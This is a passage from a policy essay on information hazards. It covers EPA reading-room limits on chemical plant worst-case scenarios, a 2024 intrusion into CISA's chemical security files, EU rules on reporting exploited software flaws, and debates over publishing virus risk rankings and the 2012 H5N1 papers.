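About 11,000 plants file plans today. At ten plants a month, and leaving aside the extra local access, one person would need 1,100 months, or about 92 years, to read all their scenarios, but 92 people could do it in a year. One commenter wanted the limit to apply to whole organizations, and the agencies replied that the law gave access to "any member of the public". A group would still have to make about 1,100 visits, show identification each time and type up its handwritten notes. The limit is strong against one curious or malicious reader, but for a large group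 it mostly adds work and the chance of being noticed. It does little to stop someone who already has a short list of plants.

Enforcement is also light. Staff check the month's sign-in sheets for the reader's name. Two commenters proposed a national database of readers, but the agencies did not want an elaborate tracking system, because of privacy concerns. For someone who visits several rooms, the signed certification may be the main obstacle.

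Officials treat the collection as the hazard and restrict the individual facts much less. Local and state officials may tell the public any figure from a scenario, aloud or in writing, as long as they don't use the format of the plan or of EPA's database. Local emergency committees may show people the paper sections for nearby plants without checking identification or keeping count. Companies may publish their own scenarios, and by August 2000 about 1,000 plants had told EPA they had done so without restriction. EPA posted a list of those plants but refused to gather the scenarios, citing security.

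This rule lets anyone read any page and limits only how quickly they can collect pages, whereas the rule for classifying compilations hides a whole list. The limit works because the government holds the only complete and reliable set. A similar limit on a monitor's list of biology preprints would achieve much less, since readers could search for the preprints themselves.

The government also offers a more limited online tool. Residents can enter an address and learn whether an accident at one or more plants might reach it, but they can't see the plants' names.

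### The case for openness

Accidents at these plants are common. According to Earthjustice's *Health and Safety Protections Against Chemical Emergencies Eliminated and Weakened*, a statement from an environmental law group that wants stricter rules, companies have reported more than 3,900 chemical releases since 2004. In that time, 113 people died, over 20,000 were injured or sought medical treatment, and more than 760,000 had to evacuate or shelter indoors.

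Attacks are much rarer. In a February 2026 proposal to change the rules for these plans, EPA (2026) cites a database of 84 intentional incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. The database contains no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant after the 1970s, but it leaves out transport and pipelines. EPA also says it knows of no new data linking public access to certain sensitive plan information with more crime or deliberate releases.

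This record can't show that posting the worst-case scenarios would be safe, because the government has never posted them as a searchable collection. It is better evidence about the rest of the plans, which were online in 2000. The accident figures are also weak evidence, because nobody knows how many of the people counted would have escaped harm if they had known more about the plants.

The best evidence that openness prevents harm comes from a different register, in which EPA has published the amounts of toxic chemicals that factories release in ordinary operation since 1989. Factories that the press called the worst polluters later cut their emissions significantly more than others did. Industry commenters attributed the cuts to other causes, such as costs and regulation. Factories chosen for unusually high emissions would also tend to show lower emissions in later years even without publicity.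 EPA replied that factories with fairly low emissions also made larger cuts if they had received bad press. That answers part of the objection, but newspapers did not choose factories at random.

Firefighters need to know what is burning before they enter a building, and residents need to know whether to leave or stay indoors. The 1999 law already lets officials obtain the scenarios to prevent, plan for or respond to releases, so the ten-plant limit mainly restricts residents and independent researchers. But the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (2026) opposes EPA's proposal, arguing that other limits in the proposal would put first responders, plant workers and neighbors at unnecessary risk.

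The right to read a plan is also less useful when the reading room is far away. On its *Chemical Hazard Information* page, the Department of Justice tells visitors to its reading rooms to make an appointment. Local emergency committees are supposed to be an easier way to get this information, but a 2023 survey found 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status. Residents in roughly a third of districts may therefore have no active committee to ask.

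The ten-plant limit also makes it difficult to compare plants. Residents who want to know whether their local plant is unusually dangerous need to see similar plants elsewhere, and the agencies' study of the benefits found that such comparisons made the scenarios most useful. Attackers want to compare plants too, so the government would have to check who is asking in order to provide comparisons only to residents.

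### Public access in 2025 and 2026

Over the past decade, the dispute has mostly been about the rest of the plans, such as chemical names and accident histories, which the 1999 law doesn't restrict. In 2017, EPA required plants to give hazard information to anyone who asked. It withdrew the requirement in 2019, arguing that combining already public facts could give "a more comprehensive picture of the vulnerabilities" of a plant.

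In 2024, EPA restored the requirement for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. About 90% of worst-case toxic releases would stay within that distance. The agency also launched the Public Data Tool, a website with a map and most of the unrestricted data.

The tool lasted about a year. EPA took it down late on a Friday in April 2025 after chemical industry lobbyists demanded its removal, according to Jacobin's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025). Health, labor and environmental groups in the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025) wrote to the agency that month asking it to restore the tool.

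EPA's February 2026 proposal would bring back a version without the map, and people could search it by county or plant name. It would show chemical names, safety data sheets, accident histories, emergency contacts and scheduled exercises. Plants would no longer have to answer individual requests. The worst-case scenarios would stay in the reading rooms. The proposal mistakenly gives the limit there as ten plants per year.

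This nearly reverses EPA's 2019 position. The agency then saw a danger in gathering scattered facts, but now prefers one federal database to thousands of separate replies from companies. Removing the map also does little to stop people from collecting the data, because the proposal describes no limit on how many counties a person may search, and such a limit is what makes the reading rooms effective.

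In *EPA's Proposed Rule Change Will Put National Security at Risk*, Bean and Kolodny (2026) argue against any central database. Both worked on protecting infrastructure at the Department of Homeland Security, and Bean led its cybersecurity agency. They argue that a database would save a hostile intelligence service the time and money needed to assemble such a list itself, and that AI and large-scale data collection have made the 2000 warning more urgent. In a formal comment posted by the Heritage Foundation, former officials add that the 2024 rule made high-risk plants disclose information that many had previously treated as protected.

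They describe a broader database than EPA does, saying it would include the number of people each plant could affect, which isn't on EPA's list. They would also give communities the names of chemicals at nearby plants, emergency contacts and evacuation advice. The remaining disagreement about content is fairly small and mainly concerns accident histories and exercises, since safety data sheets are standard documents that add little once a chemical's name is public. The larger disagreement is about whether to put everything on one searchable site.

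The tool was still offline on July 22, 2026, while EPA reviewed comments on the proposal, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*. Earthjustice was still able to analyze an April 2026 copy of EPA's database, without the worst-case sections, for its comments. An organization with lawyers and analysts can evidently still study the whole register, while a resident has to file an information request or visit a reading room. The removal has probably inconvenienced residents more than it would a determined adversary.

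### The intrusion into the government's chemical security files

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept a more sensitive register in its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system that chemical plants used to submit information for a federal anti-terrorism program. An intruder had access to the system from January 23 to 26, 2024.

CISA (2024) told the program's participants by letter which files the intruder might have reached. They included the initial surveys that plants had completed, assessments of the plants' security weaknesses, and the plans for protecting each site. The system also held user accounts and personal details that plants had submitted for the government to check against terrorist watch lists. Unlike accident scenarios, which describe what a chemical release could do, these files also described how a plant was guarded.

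CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency also found no sign that the intruder had moved into other systems, and CPO Magazine reported that it found no sign of stolen login credentials. The files were encrypted, and The Record reported that CISA told participants the intruder's type of access did not reach the encryption keys. But the agency could not rule out that someone had seen the files, and it notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people. The intrusion met the legal definition of a major incident because of the number of people and plants involved.

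The encryption is more reassuring than the lack of evidence of theft, because a careful intruder may leave few traces but can't use copied files without the keys. The files were probably safe, though CISA was not sure enough to say so.

The Record's publisher first reported the intrusion in March, and CISA then confirmed that it had taken two systems offline. CISA's letter giving participants the details is dated June 20, almost five months after the intrusion. If someone had read a plant's security plan, the plant would have kept relying on it all that time without knowing it had been read.

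The federal program had lapsed in July 2023, as Bean and Kolodny mention in their argument against EPA's database. CISA was still keeping the files online six months after its authority to run the program had ended. It had a reason to keep them, since Congress might have revived the program, but it could have moved them offline, where this intruder could not have reached them. Few people would have needed them in the meantime.

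Bean and Kolodny sensibly want EPA to consult CISA before publishing anything, but the 2024 intrusion shows that keeping a register from the public does not remove the risk of collecting it. A limit of ten plants a month slows down people who use the reading rooms, but not someone who breaks into the database.

### Europe's store of reports on exploited software flaws

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to ComplexDiscovery, this covers flaws with "reliable evidence" of malicious use. Makers file reports through a single online platform, which sends them simultaneously to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then normally passes each report to its counterparts in other countries where the product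 is sold.

European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines, and the Act itself sets out what each report must contain.

| Report on an exploited flaw | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker learns of the exploitation | That it is happening and, if known, the EU countries where the product is available |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the maker learns of it | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do |
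| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | A description of the flaw, its severity and the fix |

Makers must also report severe security incidents. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

In October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, dozens of cybersecurity experts warned against this plan in an open letter. They expected many government agencies to gain access to a running list of software with unfixed flaws. Criminals or foreign spies might steal the list, and the agencies might use it for surveillance. The experts asked lawmakers to require reports only after a fix was available and to bar governments from using those reports for surveillance.

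Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but added some protections. A manufacturer doesn't have to describe the flaw fully until a fix exists, so the early reports are less useful to anyone who steals them. National teams can delay passing on a report for security reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first receives only general information. In December 2025, the European Commission specified when such delays are allowed, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ENISA is legally responsible for the platform's security.

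These changes address part of the objection. A skilled reader can still learn from a vague report which product to examine and that someone has found a way in. Bostrom called this kind of hint an attention hazard. However, makers must report only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. If they waited for a fix before reporting, national teams would be unaware of attacks in progress, possibly including attacks on hospitals or power companies that a warning would help.

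There is little evidence yet about how well the platform performs. It was not live on June 29, 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), so makers had to prepare for a strict deadline without the tool they would need to meet it. ENISA opened it on the day the reporting duty began. By early December it had been running for less than three months, which is too short to judge whether it can keep its contents secure.

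### Stores of flaws found by AI

AI adds to a different set of records, which cover flaws that attackers may not know about yet. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to the company's model Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software. Someone has to keep a record of every flaw that such a program finds until a fix is ready. The EU requires makers to report these flaws only if someone starts exploiting them, although makers may report unexploited flaws voluntarily.

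When the rates are steady, the size of such a backlog follows a simple formula:

unfixed flaws = flaws found per week × average weeks needed to fix one

A team that finds ten flaws a week and takes 12 weeks to fix each one has about 120 unfixed flaws on file. If AI helps it find 100 a week and the fixing time stays the same, the number rises to 1,200. But the people who fix flaws have limited time, and if they can fix only 20 a week, the backlog grows by 80 every week and passes 4,000 within a year. If AI also helps write and test the fixes and cuts the time to two weeks, the backlog is 200. A program that finds flaws should therefore plan its pace around how quickly the software's developers can fix them.

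A stolen list of this kind could be worse than a stolen list of exploited flaws, since it might give attackers many openings that nobody is watching for. Some entries would be minor or impossible to use. The list would also lose value over time if attackers had AI models that could find the same flaws, but the thief could act before others had searched.

Splitting up a store of software flaws makes it very unlikely that a thief gets everything, but it doesn't by itself reduce the average loss. If one store holds 1,200 flaws and has a 5% chance of a break-in each year, the expected loss is 60 flaws a year. If 60 developers each hold 20 of those flaws and face the same 5% chance, the expected loss is still 60. Small developers may have weaker security, in which case the average loss goes up.

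Developers need the details of flaws in their software to fix them, so a central store is usually an additional copy of those details, which adds risk. The finder can reduce that risk by reporting each flaw to its developer promptly and keeping only what it needs to check that the flaw is fixed.

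## Virus discovery programs and the ranking of pandemic threats

Nobody can fix a virus that lives in wild bats the way a developer can fix a software flaw, so the people who find one can only monitor it, warn those who live nearby and prepare for an outbreak. Between 2009 and 2023, the US government backed two programs to find viruses in wildlife early and judge which ones most threatened people. Supporters hoped the programs would serve as a warning system, while critics feared that an attacker could use an accurate ranking to choose a virus.

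### The PREDICT program

Many new human diseases come from animals. *Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens* (2021), a call for applications from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), cites an analysis of 335 diseases that emerged between 1940 and 2004. About 60% came from animals, and 72% of those came from wildlife. The call also cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry 1.67 million undiscovered viruses, at least 631,000 of which could infect people.

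Field teams collect samples from animals, and laboratories look for viruses in the samples and read their genomes. Researchers then try to judge whether each virus could pass from animals to people (spillover) and whether it could then spread from person to person. Health agencies need this judgment because they can't prepare for hundreds of thousands of viruses, and most of those that can infect a person will never cause a pandemic.

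USAID's first program, PREDICT, ran from 2009 to 2020. A 2005 bird flu scare inspired it, and it cost about $207 million in its first ten years, according to a New York Times report summarized in KFF's *U.S. Government Shutting Down USAID’s Predict Program*. In the first phase, teams sampled more than 56,000 animals and tested for 28 families of viruses. In the second, they focused on four families and also studied people who lived or worked close to animals.

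The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later reviewed this kind of work. Its report, *Virus Field Research* (2024), credits PREDICT with identifying 1,173 viruses, 958 of them new. USAID's figures for the two phases add up to 1,015 new viruses, so the two agencies evidently counted a little differently.

PREDICT also tried to reduce people's exposure. Its researchers found that bats, rodents and shrews were more likely than other mammals to shed coronaviruses, and its staff worked with local officials to change how people behaved around bats. But USAID noted in 2021 that nobody had yet evaluated whether two of the program's main sets of educational materials changed what people knew or did.

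In 2021, researchers published a ranking of viruses by spillover risk, with a public tool for ranking newly discovered ones. USAID listed the tool among the program's achievements, but acknowledged in the same document that the world still lacked efficient, low-cost and standardized ways to "reliably characterize" new viruses and determine their pandemic potential.

### DEEP VZN and its closure

The second program, DEEP VZN, was supposed to close that gap. USAID budgeted up to $125 million for the program over five years and chose Washington State University (WSU) to lead it. When the project began in October, WSU (2021) planned to work with up to 12 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America and collect over 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife. It expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses, about ten times as many as PREDICT had found, in half the time.

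USAID wanted the program to share its data publicly so that others could use them to reduce risks and develop tests, medicines and vaccines. WSU planned to choose partner countries partly for their commitment to sharing data. Public sharing made sense for a program intended to help health agencies and companies worldwide, but it would also have let anyone read the results.

In December 2021, two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID's administrator, Samantha Power, to shut down DEEP VZN, according to BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite a pandemic* (2023). Power eventually told them that she would begin a review. Senator Jim Risch says in a statement posted by Vote Smart that he held up the program's funding. In July 2023, USAID told Senate aides that it was closing the program, and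 The BMJ made the decision public that September.

The critics raised different concerns. Risch thought that USAID lacked the oversight to keep newly found viruses from causing an outbreak. White House offices also worried that foreign actors could use the program's data to develop biological weapons, according to *Could our nation’s newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. Only the worry about data concerns an information hazard. A program could have either problem without the other, for example by preventing every accident but publishing a dangerous list.

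USAID's explanations were vaguer. It told The BMJ that the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Officials told GAO that studying new viruses before they had infected people no longer fitted the agency's global health priorities. USAID also said the decision was no reflection on WSU's performance (Lewiston Tribune, 2023). None of these statements mentions misuse of data, so the closure can't count as an official finding that the list would have been too dangerous.

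DEEP VZN also ended too early to be much of a test, before it could produce the warnings its supporters hoped for or the list its critics feared. It had received about 10% of its money and had not yet been allowed to start field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*.

### Esvelt's argument against prediction

Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a House subcommittee in December 2021 that the US should stop paying for this work. Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, relies mainly on three premises:

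1. An attacker has little use for a virus until someone credibly identifies it as able to cause a pandemic.
2. Once someone does, thousands of people could make it.
3. Vaccines would not be ready in time, and identifying the virus in advance would not speed them up.

The first premise depends on how rare such viruses are. Esvelt thinks nature holds millions of viruses, of which probably only a few hundred could cause a pandemic. If 300 out of three million could, someone who picked one at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding one of them. Few people would go to so much trouble for those odds. A credible list of pandemic-capable viruses would remove this obstacle, which makes it an extreme attention hazard.

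Esvelt also argues that attackers could not easily make the list themselves. Leading scientists had spent well over $100 million looking for pandemic viruses without finding "any truly credible threats", and a small group would have far less money and skill. Large states could do the research, but he thinks they have little reason to, because a pandemic would also kill their own people.

To estimate how many people could act on a list, he starts with the more than two million people who earned relevant doctorates over 30 years. He assumes that one in 20 has some suitable training and that one in 20 of those is skilled enough, which leaves about 5,000. Both fractions are guesses. If each were one in 50, the total would be about 800, which is still a lot of people to trust with such a list.

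Esvelt also argues that finding a virus before it causes a pandemic would do little to speed up vaccines. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, so knowing the virus years earlier would have saved almost no design time. Testing takes much longer, but researchers can't learn whether a vaccine protects people from a virus that isn't infecting anyone, unless they deliberately infect volunteers. An early safety trial could save some time, but Esvelt discounts this because he expects regulators to combine the first two stages of trials in any severe pandemic.

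He then asks legislators to imagine that prediction works perfectly, causes no accidents and prevents every natural pandemic, and to consider whether that would be worth giving thousands of people the power to release many pandemic viruses. He argues that if they are at all unsure, nobody needs to work out the real benefits, which would be smaller.

This cleverly avoids an argument about benefits, but it compares deaths that would certainly occur with an ability that people might never use. The answer depends on how many of those thousands would want to cause a pandemic, which the premises don't specify.

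### Doubts about the rankings

Many virologists reply that nobody can produce the list Esvelt fears. Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes (2021), in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*, argue that the data behind zoonotic risk assessments are incomplete, biased and changing quickly as researchers discover more viruses. As a result, the assessments largely pick out the animal groups that scientists have studied most.

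*The future of zoonotic risk prediction* (2021) explains why better software can't easily solve this problem. Researchers know of only a few hundred viruses that have passed from animals to people. Models trained on such a small sample will usually underestimate the danger of unfamiliar viruses, the ones discovery programs exist to assess.

One of the experts GAO consulted said that field research had not led to any prediction of which viruses would spill over. Others thought that predictions of where outbreaks would occur were improving, especially for particular viruses and regions. GAO also cites a 2016 paper that warned of another outbreak from coronaviruses similar to the one behind the SARS outbreak of 2002. The warning was right about the group of viruses, but it did not identify the one that caused COVID-19 three years later, and it did not prevent the pandemic.

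Esvelt and these virologists reach similar conclusions about funding. In a 2018 comment in *Nature*, excerpted in KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*, Edward Holmes and two colleagues wrote that "no amount of DNA sequencing" could show when or where the next outbreak would appear. Esvelt cites their comment to show that prediction has little benefit. But if prediction doesn't work, it also produces no credible list, so his first premise doesn't apply. His position is still consistent, because he can say that a program wastes money if it fails and is dangerous if it succeeds. He can't, however, treat the danger as present while relying on evidence that the method fails.

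### Why accuracy increases the hazard

A more accurate ranking is more useful to both defenders and attackers. Suppose a program finds 10,000 viruses, five of which could cause a pandemic.

| Ranking | Viruses on the shortlist | Pandemic-capable viruses among them | Chance that a random pick is one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Rough | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Accurate | 10 | 4 | 40% |

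The rough ranking lets a health agency set aside 95% of the viruses and still keep four of the five that matter. An attacker who picked one virus from the same shortlist would be wrong more than 99% of the time. With the accurate ranking, the shortlist is one-fiftieth as long and the attacker's pick is 50 times more likely to be right.

The danger can grow even faster than the accuracy, because it depends on whether anyone trusts the list:

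chance of harm = chance that someone acts on the list × chance that their pick is right

If better evidence doubles both, their product quadruples. A computer prediction that a virus is dangerous might be right, but few people would risk much on it. Esvelt therefore worries most about laboratory experiments that would confirm the danger, which he compares to nuclear tests.

By this reasoning, the 2021 ranking probably does little harm and only modest good. It ranks viruses by their risk of reaching people, while Esvelt is concerned with those that would then spread widely. DEEP VZN differed because USAID wanted better assessments of pandemic potential and wanted the data made public. The better the program worked, the more dangerous its publications would have become. Before it found anything, the program needed a rule for when to stop publishing.

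Defenders can often manage with less detail than an attacker needs. In Bangladesh, people catch the Nipah virus from palm sap that infected bats have fed on, so field researchers designed bamboo screens that keep the bats away from the sap. They had to know how the virus reached people, and a ranking of unknown viruses would not have helped. Health agencies can also watch a market or a type of animal without knowing which of its viruses is the most dangerous. A program could therefore publish its findings about places, animals and behavior while withholding its assessments of individual viruses.

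### Natural outbreaks and deliberate ones

Staff of the discovery programs regard nature as the greater threat. Felix Lankester, who led DEEP VZN at WSU, expected spillovers to become more frequent as wild areas break up. Esvelt himself lists five pandemics since 1889 that each killed more than a million people, which implies an average of at least 38,000 deaths a year over about 130 years. The true average is much higher, because the 1918 flu alone killed tens of millions.

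Estimates for deliberate epidemics are far less certain. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. He estimates that about 89,000 people could already engineer viruses, compared with Esvelt's 5,000, but he thinks fewer than one in a million of them would try in any year. He puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% and the average yearly toll at about 2,000 deaths, with a range from 146 to 35,000. Nearly all of those deaths would come in rare disasters.

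On these figures, natural pandemics are at least 19 times as deadly as attacks by lone individuals, so the programs' staff are probably right about which risk is larger. That alone doesn't justify making a list, because the decision depends on how much the list would change each risk. Suppose it doubled the toll from attacks, adding 2,000 deaths a year. Even with the low figure of 38,000 natural deaths a year, the list would have to prevent only about 5% of them to offset that increase. If it prevented 1%, it would save 380 lives a year while causing 2,000 deaths.

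Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Participants in GAO's expert meeting said that virus field research has not been shown to prevent any pandemic and cannot be, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. They did describe local measures that field research had helped inspire, such as the bamboo screens. These benefits are real but much smaller than the one programs like DEEP VZN promised.

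### Vaccines and surveillance

Supporters have better evidence that studying animal viruses helps once an outbreak has begun. GAO's experts said that field research during the SARS outbreak improved scientists' understanding of the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and that this contributed to the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines. This is a fair reply to Esvelt, who counts only the days it takes to design a vaccine once scientists know what to target. However, that research studied a virus already infecting people, so it doesn't show that ranking unknown viruses would help.

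GAO's example for treatments is weaker. Research on how coronaviruses infect cells led doctors to try an existing drug on COVID-19 patients. The published case that GAO cites involved only one woman, whose symptoms came under control but who might have recovered without the drug.

A ranking could in theory help companies decide which vaccines to start early. GAO's experts said developers usually wait until they know more about a new virus's potential to make many people sick, partly because vaccines are expensive. But a company would want a very reliable ranking before spending that much, and such a ranking would also be useful to an attacker. Early vaccine work is therefore the proposed benefit that is hardest to separate from the hazard.

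Surveillance is much less disputed. Esvelt wanted to move money from prediction to early warning. Holmes and colleagues wanted to watch for infections in people, and Wille and colleagues recommended looking for viruses where people and animals meet. USAID told GAO that it had historically spent much more on human disease surveillance than on virus field research.

Esvelt had proposed keeping early warning work and stopping only the experiments that confirm a virus's danger, which he estimated make up considerably less than 1% of virology. Recent US cuts have not distinguished between the two. The Trump administration shut down USAID in early 2025, as Zeldes, Dudzik and Steinbrook recount in *USAID-Funded Clinical Trials Affected by the Trump Administration’s Stop-Work Order*. That June, the National Institutes of Health ended a network of ten research centers on emerging diseases, calling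 its work "unsafe for Americans" without explaining the risk, according to SafetyNews New Zealand. One of the projects that closed had tracked high-risk viruses and strengthened outbreak response in Africa and Southeast Asia, the Global Health Technologies Coalition reports.

The cuts also don't stop research elsewhere. Esvelt had hoped that if the US and its allies held back, others probably would too, at least for some years. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said scientific incentives favor identifying pandemic-capable viruses and that he had seen no counter-incentive nearly as strong. A long delay therefore seems unlikely without rules that apply in many countries.

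### AI predictions since 2025

AI could change how accurate the rankings are and how many people can make them. TIME reported that researchers in 2024 were urging regulators to pay special attention to AI models trained on sensitive new data that link viral genomes to pandemic potential.

Righetti lists identifying a suitable virus as one of three barriers that AI might lower. A model could do this by predicting something new or by combining sensitive results from existing papers, which would be an aggregation hazard. He estimates that AI help with laboratory work and planning alone would raise the average toll from lone attackers to 14,000 deaths a year, and that adding virus discovery would raise it to 50,000. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range of 3,000 to 984,000, and it assumes that nobody adds safeguards.

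Others are concerned about AI that does more than predict. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026), including Esvelt, argue in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* that combining AI models with automated experiments on pathogens poses serious risks.

Current predictions from genomes alone are still rough, like the ranking in the example. *Infectome Landscape of Rodents and Shrews in Guangdong Province*, a 2026 study of wildlife in southern China, used software to rank the viruses it found. The software rated more of them as high-risk than the researchers had expected, but they call such tools preliminary and say that their accuracy needs further testing. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* similarly notes that researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but that this does not show AI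 can design a pandemic virus.

If these tools become reliable, anyone with the software and public genomes could recreate a withheld ranking, so developers would have to decide who may use the model as well as who may read its results. Esvelt's distinction between a prediction and a confirmed result would still matter until the software had been right often enough for people to trust it without an experiment.

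## The attempt to redact the H5N1 bird flu papers

In December 2011, a US advisory panel recommended that two journals publish papers on bird flu without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The panel expected governments to pass those details privately to scientists who needed them. Nobody found a workable way to do that, and by the end of June 2012 both journals had published the data and methods.

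### Two manuscripts and the first recommendation

H5N1 is a flu virus that mainly infects birds. People rarely catch it, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by 2012 had died. Health officials had long worried that the virus might evolve to spread easily from person to person. In 2011, two laboratories with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that it could potentially spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

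The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. The board had faced a similar choice in 2005, when it recommended full publication of papers on reviving the 1918 flu virus. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* quotes board member Paul Keim, who had "some regrets" about that decision and wished the board had had more time.

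This time, the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the advice on, although it could not compel the researchers or editors to follow it. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints the official statements and an article in which 22 board members explained their reasoning. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and wrote that the harm from full publication would exceed the benefits.

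In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. It accepted the risk so that governments could prepare in case the virus evolved the same ability in nature. Its advice also created an attention hazard, since anyone who read the news knew which two laboratories had results that the US government considered too dangerous to publish.

### The search for a way to share the details

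When NIH announced the board's advice on December 20, it said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. On January 20, 2012, the two teams and other flu researchers agreed to stop certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed what to do, but the pause lasted about a year. Both journals also delayed publication.

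The World Health Organization (WHO) had a particular reason for concern. In 2011, after several years of difficult negotiations, its member states had adopted a framework for sharing flu viruses. Countries where dangerous strains circulate were to provide samples, and recipients were to share the resulting benefits. Both teams had obtained viruses through WHO's network. Letting American officials choose who could read the results might have looked like a breach of that agreement, even though the samples predated it.

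WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17. They included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, the participants read both the full and redacted versions of the papers. They then considered how a system for sharing the missing details would work:

- what criteria someone would have to meet to get access
- which organization would be in charge
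- how to send the information securely
- whether the recipients could keep it confidential

Some participants observed that no practical system existed for sharing the redacted details with the laboratories that needed them. Those laboratories were scattered around the world, and any arrangement would have to satisfy both national and international law. The participants agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers because the public health need was urgent. They preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and a plan to explain the research to the public. They also thought that other research might need a controlled-access system in the future.

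### The second vote

The researchers revised their manuscripts after the Geneva meeting, and NIH asked the board to review them again. The board met in private on March 29 and 30. It questioned both researchers, heard from flu specialists, journal editors and security experts, and received unpublished data on the spread of H5N1 and a classified briefing.

The board then unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasons on each side.

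| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's revised paper to cause serious harm? | No, because the altered virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it appeared to be both |
| Would the details help health agencies? | They might improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Probably not soon, and they might distract from more important natural changes |
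| Did the government need a way to share sensitive findings selectively? | Yes, urgently | Yes, urgently |

The two sides disagreed about what the paper showed as well as how much risk to accept. They all had the same manuscript and had heard from its author, but they could not agree on how dangerous the virus was. In a redaction system, someone has to judge the danger before deciding what to remove.

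The board also seems to have adopted a stricter standard for withholding research. In January, members justified redaction by saying that the harm of publication exceeded the benefits. In March, the board said it supported open communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. The March standard would allow a paper that would do slightly more harm than good, while the January standard would not. Some members could therefore have changed their votes without becoming less worried. The board did not say that it had changed its standard, so this is only a possible part of the explanation.

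In its second recommendation, the board still said that certain additional information known to Fouchier should stay out of the paper because someone might be able to misuse it directly. This small redaction was easier to carry out because the material was not in the manuscript.

The health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

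### Michael Osterholm's objection

Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, though he voted to publish Kawaoka's. In a six-page letter to NIH that leaked in April, he accused officials of choosing an agenda and speakers that would lead the board to reverse its advice. Maher reported the accusation for *Nature* in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. The fullest account is *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's center publishes.

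Osterholm thought officials wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a careful comparison of risks and benefits, though he did not accuse anyone of a sinister motive. His main complaint was about who had advised the board. The experts who discussed whether less skilled people could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves, so the decision would affect them. He also said nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance had spoken, and he called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard.

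Osterholm's letter also mentioned that Fouchier had told the board about another result that was not in the manuscript. Osterholm expected this result to become the next disputed paper and asked how the board would treat it differently. In his view, the board had only "kicked the can down the road".

The published reply came from Amy Patterson, an NIH official, rather than from the board. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she wrote that Osterholm had misunderstood the board's task, which was to judge the revised manuscripts and the new data, not simply to reconsider its December advice. She said that NIH had sent members a draft agenda on March 21 and that neither she nor the board's staff could find any comments from him.

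Patterson also said that the board consists of experts chosen for their impartiality, and that most of them had concluded after a long discussion that the papers would not immediately help someone do harm. An official from the Department of Agriculture and an assistant director-general of WHO had represented surveillance at the meeting. Many members had told Patterson that the security briefing was thorough and helpful.

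Osterholm also said he had tried to get a group of senior flu experts invited, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him.

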